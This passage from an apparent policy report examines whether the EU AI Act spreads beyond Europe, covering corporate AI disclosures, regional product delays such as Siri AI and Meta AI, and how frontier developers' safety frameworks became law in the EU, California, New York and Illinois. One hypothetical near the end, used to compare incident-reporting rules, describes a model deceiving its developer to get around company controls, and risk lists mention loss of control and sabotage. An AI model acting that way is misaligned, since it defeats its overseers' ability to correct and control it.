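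Euronews first wrote that the non-EU companies that cite the EU AI Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later in the same article explained that the Act binds foreign companies too. The later explanation is closer to the law. The location of a company's headquarters does not show whether it supplies the EU market or whether people there use its systems' output.

Euronews's reporting suggests that many of the companies that cite the Act have duties under it. It describes American companies with a large European business, British, Swiss and Norwegian companies with close ties to the EU, and Asian technology companies in global AI supply chains. Some of the Asian suppliers may have no duties under the Act but follow parts of it because their contracts with European customers require it, not because they freely chose one standard for the whole world.

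Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI also appear in the article as companies that voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's Code of Practice. But like Cohere, they sell in Europe and must meet the underlying duties anyway.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, gives three reasons why the Act may spread: companies need access to the EU market, the Act reaches beyond Europe, and its fines are high. Only a fourth point, the cost of running separate governance systems, would lead companies to follow the Act elsewhere, as in Bradford's theory. The article gives no example of a company that extended the Act's safeguards for this reason, and it notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

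The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO interpret the AI Act's popularity as a sign that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that companies adopt the framework voluntarily.

The de facto Brussels effect could also extend beyond the 96 companies, because a company can apply European safeguards worldwide without mentioning the Act in its annual report. To measure voluntary adoption, researchers would need to know where each company sells its AI and what it does for people the Act does not protect.

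### Written policies and daily practice

Companies publish far more about strategy than about the controls that would put it into effect.

| What companies report | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
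| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

An impact assessment should identify where a system could do harm, and human oversight should give someone the authority to step in. Of the 836 companies that report some kind of assessment, only about 240 also report a policy on human oversight. The rest may have unpublished policies, but outsiders cannot tell who would act on their assessments.

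Euronews overstated the 12.4% finding by describing the policies as requiring people to review individual AI decisions. The researchers counted policies under which a human oversees AI systems. A manager who checks a hiring tool's error rates once a month oversees it without reviewing any applicant's rejection. Euronews adds that nearly half of the companies with such a policy have not worked out how it operates in practice.

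Disclosures can also understate what companies do. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler, the foundation's director of responsible business, writes that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessment, but that figure is the share that do not report one. The GDPR already requires companies to assess data processing that is likely to put people at high risk, so some of the European companies that report no assessment have almost certainly done so.

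Fowler also gives the 18% that report a data protection assessment as a share of the companies that assess AI at all, while the UNESCO report gives it as a share of the whole sample. The report's version fits the figures better. Its figures for five kinds of assessment add up to 55%, but they would add up to at least 100% if they were shares of the companies with at least one kind.

Hiring shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Only 447 companies, or 15% of the sample, state publicly that they use AI in human resources, and about 33 of those report consulting diversity and inclusion staff on AI projects. In the full sample, 9% report controls against bias, and about five of those companies (2%) name an outside audit as the control.

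Companies that cite the AI Act tend to have better disclosure, according to Euronews. Among them, non-EU companies do better than EU companies on having a clear strategy, board oversight and openness about data, while EU companies are more likely to offer training (49.4% against 40.6%). The non-EU companies are mostly in technology, communication and finance, where companies disclose more in general. Size also matters, as 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion publish an AI strategy, against 33% of those worth under $2 billion. A comparison that ignores industry and size therefore cannot show that the Act improved governance.

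Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Euronews expected the law to change this from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. The Act will in any case require mainly public services, lenders and insurers to assess effects on fundamental rights, so an employer like the Munich pump company will not have to do this for its hiring tool.

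### What 40 manufacturers think of EU rules abroad

The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank with a free-market outlook, surveyed companies together with wvib, an association of about 1,060 mostly family-owned industrial companies in the state of Baden-Württemberg. *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026), published in February, reports the 40 replies.

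Of the 40 companies, 29 agreed at least partly that their products must meet EU requirements when sold outside the EU. Twenty-eight, or 70%, called this a disadvantage overall, and three called it an advantage. The main reason was cost, with 20 companies describing higher production costs as a very significant disadvantage and another 12 as a major one. Many also disliked having less freedom to design products for particular markets. Most considered the benefits, chiefly greater legal certainty in new markets, small.

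This unhappiness does not contradict Bradford's theory. A company can find one strict version cheaper than two versions and still wish the strict rule did not exist. The managers were probably comparing current rules with lighter ones, whereas the formula covers only the company's choice between one version and two.

Kullas and colleagues also asked about rules that govern companies' operations rather than their products. Thirteen of the 40 companies always or frequently apply EU rules on AI and cybersecurity when they manufacture outside the EU. Nineteen rarely or never do, and eight did not know or did not answer. Sixteen always or frequently apply the EU's data protection rules, which are older, but a difference of three companies is too small to mean much.

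Opinions of the process rules were milder: 17 companies called them a disadvantage and 11 an advantage. Some respondents said the parent company in the EU adopts the stricter rules first, then passes them to its foreign sites, which spreads the cost of adjustment across the group. Others valued competing on more equal terms. An internal policy on hiring tools is more like these process rules than a product standard, so a European parent may meet less resistance to it than the 70% suggests.

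About 70% of the companies named the EU's influence on international technical standards as a strong reason why its product rules spread, and half named the strictness of the rules. If they are right, the AI Act may spread slowly at first, because the European standards meant to specify its requirements for high-risk systems are still unfinished.

The survey has serious limits. Kullas and colleagues do not explain how they chose the companies, which probably belong to the regional association. Even in a random sample of 40, the 32.5% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way. Because the survey combines AI with cybersecurity, a company with secure factory networks and no AI could answer "always". The questions also cover what companies must do "de jure or de facto", so a legal duty in Turkey, a customer's demand in Brazil and a free choice in Texas all produce the same answer.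 Kullas and colleagues write that it is too early to judge the Brussels effect for AI.

### Who decides inside the company

Larger surveys offer some evidence on how far companies centralise AI decisions. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, reports that about 48% of respondents to its 2026 global survey have a chief AI officer, as do 83% of those in finance. Only 4% name that officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments. Verdantix concludes that companies are centralising AI budgets faster than the authority to decide.

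A group can therefore have a senior person in charge of AI who cannot refuse a project that another executive wants. But these figures concern spending, and they do not show whether headquarters or the Denver office may relax a bias test. A group with a central budget may have strict global rules or almost none.

KPMG's *AI trust and governance emerge as competitive edge* (2026), a survey of more than 1,750 senior leaders in 20 countries, found that only 28% of their organisations track operational or revenue results linked to trusted AI. KPMG sells advice on the subject, so it has an incentive to find a shortage, but the figure is consistent with how few companies disclose registers or oversight policies. A parent company that does not track results centrally will struggle to notice when a local office departs from the common baseline.

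The clearest published statement about central and local rules comes from Vodafone, a British telecoms group and one of the 14 companies that worked with the UNESCO researchers. Its global privacy policy follows local law and sets a baseline for countries with no equivalent law. Bradford's theory predicts that companies will extend rules in this way, but the policy concerns privacy rather than AI. The researchers also did not independently check how Vodafone applies it.

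### Where disclosure, opinion and conduct part ways

Companies admit more in anonymous surveys than in annual reports. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a McKinsey survey in which 88% of companies used AI in at least one business function in 2025, twice the share that publishes an AI strategy. The samples differ, but a gap that wide suggests many companies use AI and publish little about how they control it.

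Disclosure can also grow faster than the practices it describes. The Irish Examiner's *EU firms disclosing more detail on use of artificial intelligence* describes a review in which the number of companies reporting performance indicators for AI rose from 13 in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from companies publishing what they already measured rather than starting to measure.

Disclosures and opinions do agree that EU rules reach companies with business in Europe. Both also fit the prediction that groups extend documents more readily than labour, since strategies are common and human oversight policies are rare. However, strategies are also the easiest to publish, so this pattern would appear even if companies applied strategies and oversight policies equally.

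Neither source records what companies do. If the Toronto group's annual report mentioned the AI Act, the UNESCO researchers would count the group as a non-EU company that cites the Act, although Toronto has legal duties under it as the provider of Munich's tool. They would probably miss the explanation letters that Toronto sends to rejected applicants in Ontario, which no law requires, because an annual report would hardly mention them. A survey could find the letters by asking employers what they give rejected applicants in places where the law requires nothing.

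## Products changed, delayed or withheld by region

A company may launch a product later in one region, bar users there through its licence, switch off or alter a feature, or sell a different version. Launch dates, licences and release notes show these differences, but annual reports rarely mention them.

### How often AI models reach Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is the largest count of late launches. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these models later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all. In the UK, the figure was 7%.

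The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting EU and UK cases separately. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine were mainly due to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main legal barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

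Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or UK. They released some models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model as well as the restricted Mythos. The researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

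In 2024, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the most capable model at the time. European developers could build products on the model from the first day, so a rule against supplying it in Europe did not cause the delay.

The table lists some well-known delays in consumer products.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law that the company or commentators cited |
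|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text chat only | Data protection |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice | September 2024 | October 2024 | AI Act |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
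| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | No date | Digital Markets Act |

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest online platforms. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let rivals' products use the same system features as its own. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Apple has repeatedly blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for delaying features there. Pixel Envy's *Apple Says AirPods Live Translation Is Coming to the E.U. Next Month* quotes a statement in which Apple attributed the late launch of Live Translation to the extra engineering that the DMA required. PPC Land's *Apple criticizes Digital Markets Act impact on EU users* also lists iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac, among the features that Apple delayed.

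The largest dispute concerns Siri AI, a new version of Apple's assistant that can search a person's messages and act inside other apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced in June that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. Apple argued that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), as regulators interpreted it, would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, without enough protection against hijacking. It had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rivals use the same features safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

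In its *EU Citizens Q&A*, the European Commission maintains that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching the product, and that Apple made no compliant proposal and only asked for an exemption of more than 18 months. Rivals would get equivalent access only with the user's consent, and the law lets gatekeepers take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the operating system. A Commission spokesman told reporters that an exemption would have denied other assistants an equal chance on iPhones, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

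EU law allows Apple to launch Siri AI only if it shares the features with rivals from the first day, and Apple decided not to launch on those terms. Siri AI came out elsewhere on 14 September 2026, and iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) confirmed that the EU would not get it at first.

Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on Mac computers and its Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, traces the difference to the DMA, whose gatekeeper duties apply only to designated platforms. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. The AI Act and the GDPR apply equally to Macs and iPhones, so neither easily explains why Apple withheld the assistant from the iPhone but not the Mac.

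The European Commission has told Google what it must do by 2027 to open Android to competing AI assistants, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*. Under the measures proposed in April 2026, a rival assistant could send an email or order food through the user's apps. Google could make the change on all Android phones or only on those in the EU.

These differences also affect a group's own staff. If the Toronto company issues iPhones to all its recruiters, those in Denver can ask Siri AI about an applicant's email, but those in Munich cannot. The group's register should therefore record which product contains a feature and where that feature is available.

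### Data protection and the wait for Meta AI

In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. It paused after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, found fault with the plan. It then withheld its new multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU, as CEPA describes. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025. Two months later Meta began training on Europeans' posts, after regulators clarified what they expected and a German court refused to stop it.

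The GDPR's text did not change during that time, so legal uncertainty probably caused much of the delay. The EU and UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU saw more delays. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* similarly attributes this difference to EU regulators enforcing their laws more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they applied to language models. Meta also had the highest rates of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in the UK.

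The clearest claim that the AI Act delayed a product concerns OpenAI. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, reported that people cited the DMA for Apple's delays, the GDPR for Meta's and the AI Act for OpenAI's. OpenAI launched Advanced Voice, a spoken mode for ChatGPT, in September 2024 but delayed it in Europe by several weeks. Some commentators attributed this to the Act's ban on emotion recognition, since the feature responds to a speaker's tone, but the ban covers only workplaces and schools and did not apply until February 2025. OpenAI also delayed the feature in the UK and Switzerland, which the Act does not cover.

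Privacy rules can delay protective features too. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. It left out the EU, Britain and South Korea, as well as Texas and Illinois, which have their own laws on biometric data. Taylor Wessing quotes a Meta executive complaining that European regulation can slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools".

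Consumer advocates dispute that late launches are a loss. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that people miss nothing when a company cannot guarantee that its product is lawful. His argument is strongest where the wait changed the product, as with Meta AI, which arrived in the EU with fewer features. It is weaker for Live Translation, because Europeans who waited got much the same tool as everyone else.

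### Licences that exclude users by place

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can refuse permission to use it in a particular country, though it cannot switch the model off there. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 with two multimodal models and two smaller text-only ones. The Llama 3.2 terms grant no rights to the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. These restrictions do not apply to people who use a finished product that contains one of the models.

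Whether the exclusion applies depends on which company in a group does the development. The Toronto parent could build its hiring tool on a multimodal Llama model, and recruiters in Munich could probably use the tool as end users. If engineers in Munich downloaded the model to adapt the tool to German CVs, they would have no licence, because their employer is a separate company based in the EU.

The Chinese technology company Tencent released its HunyuanVideo model in December 2024 under a licence that excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea and forbids using the model's output there. If marketing staff in Toronto made a pump advertisement with the model, their colleagues in Munich could not lawfully show it to customers.

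The ban on using output could protect Tencent from the AI Act, which can cover a foreign provider when people in the EU use its system's output. That would explain why Tencent excluded the EU, but not why it excluded the UK and South Korea. The UK had no general AI law, and South Korea passed one only later that month, but both had strict data protection laws. Tencent did not give a reason in its terms.

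These exclusions depend on users obeying the licence, since anyone can copy the files once they are public. A group that checks licences before staff download a model will comply, but a hobbyist in an excluded region may never read the terms.

### A separate version for China

Apple Intelligence will arrive later in mainland China and in a different version. In July 2026 the Chinese regulator gave it the clearance required for public AI services. Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen model will run the service on Apple's devices in China. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) adds, citing an unnamed source, that Apple will also use models from Baidu. Neither Apple nor the regulator gave a launch date at the time.

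Four months earlier, Apple Intelligence had appeared on iPhones across mainland China for a few hours. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* cites a Shanghai lawyer who thought the mistake could lead to administrative penalties. The episode suggests that a setting, rather than missing software, was keeping the feature off those phones. One wrong change to such a setting can put a company in breach of local law across a whole country, so changes to it need the same approval as a launch.

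In a group that uses the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, employees in Shanghai and Toronto may use a feature with the same name but get answers from different models. Tests in Toronto would reveal little about how the feature behaves in Shanghai, so the group should register the two versions as separate systems.

### Changes that companies shipped everywhere

Since the EU AI Act's transparency duties began in August 2026, Anthropic's marking of Claude's output has been the clearest case of a company changing a product worldwide instead of only in Europe. Other companies' marks are harder to attribute to the Act. Google introduced SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated images, in 2023. OpenAI began attaching records of origin to its images in February 2024, six months before the Act entered into force. Neither confined its marks to Europe. The Act may keep companies from dropping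 marks they first adopted for other reasons.

Marks suit worldwide use because they cost little per image and hardly change the product. A mark added only for European users would also miss many of the pictures Europeans see.

A region's rules on training data can also affect users elsewhere, in a less visible way. While Meta kept Europeans' posts out of its training data, the models it trained were also used in the United States. An EU privacy rule therefore changed the product for everyone, though Americans would not have noticed.

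### Which rules divide a product

These cases broadly fit the theory that companies divide products where doing so costs little. Apple can switch Siri AI off by region without building another assistant. When the DMA required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, it allowed them in the EU in 2024 and in Japan only after a similar law took effect there, but kept its own store as the only one on American iPhones. Companies can limit such changes to the places that require them when the rules concern what a platform must open to rivals or what a user sees on the screen.

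Duties on how a developer trains or tests a model are harder to confine to one market. If a company tests a shared model for security flaws to satisfy the EU and fixes what it finds, users in every country get the safer model. Bans usually make products differ between markets, because a company can remove the prohibited function in one market.

China is an exception, because Apple is dividing the product at its most expensive point, the model. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about early forks would lead us to expect one compliant model everywhere, but China's content rules prevent that, and the Chinese market is large enough to cover the cost of a second model.

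Much of the evidence on product delays is of little use for judging the AI Act's effects. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so they have not forced any company to choose between one version of a product and two. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) notes that the EU's amendments followed sustained industry pressure. Companies that want further changes have a reason to blame the Act for delays with other causes.

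### What launch dates leave out

Comparing regions reveals missing products but not cases where a company quietly meets an EU rule everywhere. GovAI's researchers measured delays against the American launch, so a model held back for three weeks in every country to finish its EU paperwork would show no delay in their data. A planned feature dropped worldwide because Europe would not allow it would not appear at all.

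Companies also choose which obstacles to publicise. On the day Apple published its long complaint about the DMA, it gave China one sentence in its announcement of Siri AI, writing that the assistant would be unavailable there while the company worked through regulatory requirements (Apple, 2026). Yet the EU was getting Siri AI on two devices and China on none. Apple may expect public pressure to work better in Brussels than in Beijing. Researchers who classify delays by companies' public explanations will therefore probably overcount European causes.

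The GovAI figures also cover only four large American developers and count whole models, so they miss features that smaller companies removed before launch. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. A developer that removed a feature for all customers, not just European ones, extended the rule's effect beyond Europe without announcing it.

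Researchers could look for a de facto Brussels effect by recording what products do in several countries before and after each EU deadline, and checking for changes that appear everywhere at once. A change that reached Chicago and Paris in the same week, with no American law to explain it, would be better evidence of the effect than the absence of a delay. One such deadline fell in August 2026, and the next large one is in December 2027.

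## How developers' safety policies became law

Lawmakers drew on frontier developers' safety policies when they wrote rules on severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The Toronto pump maker does not train frontier models, so these rules do not apply to it.

### The first frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

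In most frameworks, the developer describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promised not to release a model that reached this threshold until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

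At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Four more joined later. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

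METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who copies them to run it. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing thorough enough to bring out a model's full abilities, without which a model could cross a threshold undetected.

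These counts show whether a policy covers a topic, not how strict the policy is. Cohere's framework, for example, focuses more on malware and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophes.

### The EU turns practice into a code

The AI Act gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models four extra duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. The Commission can also add models below this threshold or exempt models above it.

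The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the EU had independent experts write the Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to write a framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and follow it. The framework must set measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The developer must base its decision to continue with or release a model on whether the risks are acceptable.

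Much of this was already company policy. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared public industry frameworks with the Code's safety measures in 2025 and found a great deal of alignment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The overlap is unsurprising, because developers commented on drafts of the Code. The researchers compared only documents, so their findings cannot show that companies did what their frameworks described.

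The Code went further than most companies on some points. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation, such as large-scale interference in elections

Only two of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, those of Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA, listed manipulation as a risk.

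### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Companies that refuse to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) are still bound by the EU AI Act. Meta, which did not sign, must show the Commission that it meets the same duties in some other adequate way, and xAI, which signed only part of the Code, must do so for transparency and copyright. Signing brings some legal certainty but not immunity, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

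Signing the Code matters most where the Act is vague. The Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on AI systems rather than the models inside them, so it may not cover the theft of a model's weights. The Code and the Commission's guidelines both count a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither text is binding. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that OpenAI, as a signatory, has promised to report within five days.

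### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond company practice. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on owners of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

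New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection, made in a memorandum, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. Legislators had by then dropped a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk, a requirement for outside evaluation, and protection for whistleblowers.

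Illinois also followed California, but its SB 315 kept one of the requirements that the other two states had dropped, that each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. The table below relies mainly on a comparison by METR (2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
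| Coverage | Models above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | As California |
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers for each risk | Developer sets and describes its own | As California, in more detail | As California |
| Evaluations | Required, with adequate staff, time and computing power | Developer describes its method and summarises its results | As California | As California |
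| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York |
| Publication | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework, and a report with each new model | As California | As California |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required; developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | As California | Yearly audit of compliance |
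| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |

The American laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. The EU's rules also cover harm to fundamental rights and disruption of infrastructure.

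The EU also covers more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations, made by xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS infers that California's main duties would reach only those two companies. That count is probably too low, because Epoch estimates figures that developers often keep secret, and Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with SB 53.

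No single set of rules is the strictest on every point. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the Code must tell the AI Office within five days. California requires no report, because it counts the theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls but causes no harm, California requires a report within 15 days and New York will require one within 72 hours, while the Code's categories do not clearly cover the case. A developer that wants one incident procedure worldwide has to combine the requirements of all three.

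### The company writes the standard and the law enforces it

SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's safety framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, security of the weights and the use of outside evaluators. It lets developers decide what to write about each subject and does not specify how dangerous a model may be. Developers must publish their frameworks and comply with them, and the state can fine those that do not.

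Suppose a developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release. A year later, it skips the tests because a rival is about to launch. The company could be fined up to $1 million for breaking its promise, even though SB 53 doesn't require two weeks of outside testing. A competitor that never made the promise could release a model of the same size without outside tests and not break that part of the law, provided it disclosed that no outsiders had been involved.

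The FTC already holds companies to their privacy policies in much the same way. SB 53 also requires a written safety policy and lists the subjects it must cover.

Holding developers to their own safety policies lets legislators regulate a technology they expect to change quickly without writing technical limits into a statute. It also makes a law easier to pass, because companies already have most of the paperwork. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, although the company would have preferred a federal law. In Anthropic's view, the law turned practices that responsible developers already followed into duties that nobody could quietly abandon later. The drawback is that a company can limit its legal risk by promising less.

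The EU uses company-written frameworks too, but gives the regulator more say over the content. The Code requires "adequate" security and "acceptable" risk, so the AI Office can tell a signatory that its framework is too weak. California's attorney general can more easily penalize a developer for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

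Compliance is hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Large developers must send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, but they write those summaries themselves. Illinois's auditors will be able to see internal records, but they will check whether a developer followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

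### One framework or several

None of the four frontier developers compared here has published separate frameworks for California and the EU, though they could. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead separated what the law requires from what they do voluntarily.

| Developer | Public document that serves legal duties | Separate voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
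| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | None |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, updated June 2026 | None found |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. Someone comparing published documents would therefore miss whatever OpenAI tells only the AI Office. OpenAI also writes one report per model, which it calls a model report for the EU and a transparency report for California.

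OpenAI divides responsibility by company. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees severe risks there. Some duties also apply in only one place. For example, OpenAI follows the Code in promising to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Other multinational groups use a similar structure, with a common baseline and local annexes, but OpenAI puts both in one document.

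Much of the legal framework repeats the voluntary one. The legal framework's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons is worded almost identically to the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The voluntary policy can define catastrophe differently and does not depend on how much computing power a model needed. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

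Anthropic's two documents overlap less. According to its transparency page, the voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; and manipulation. Outsiders must read both to know what Anthropic has promised, but only a breach of the compliance framework clearly exposes the company to a fine under SB 53.

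Google has kept a single document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, welcomes this and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate theirs. One document makes it harder for a company to keep its stronger promises out of the regulator's reach. But a company that expects fines for every broken promise may be less willing to include ambitious ones. In its framework, Google promises outside review only "where required or appropriate".

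xAI changed its document to fit the law. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 became the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework by December, close to the name that SB 53 uses, and xAI (2025) declared that the new version complied with California's act. By June 2026 xAI (2026) was using terms that it credited to the EU Code. The same company has sued Colorado over its AI law, so its objection is evidently not to every state rule.

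### Whether this is a Brussels effect

CSIS doubts that the EU exported these rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that most state bills use, and the EU's negotiators used the order as a benchmark. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same people worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. The same few developers also lobbied in each jurisdiction.

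That account explains the shared structure well, but it explains the spread of manipulation as a risk category less well, because no American state requires developers to assess manipulation. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework did not mention manipulation, but by July 2026 its description of the framework did. OpenAI's 2025 policy did not track manipulation as a category, but its 2026 legal framework does. Both companies added the category after signing the Code, so the EU is the most likely cause.

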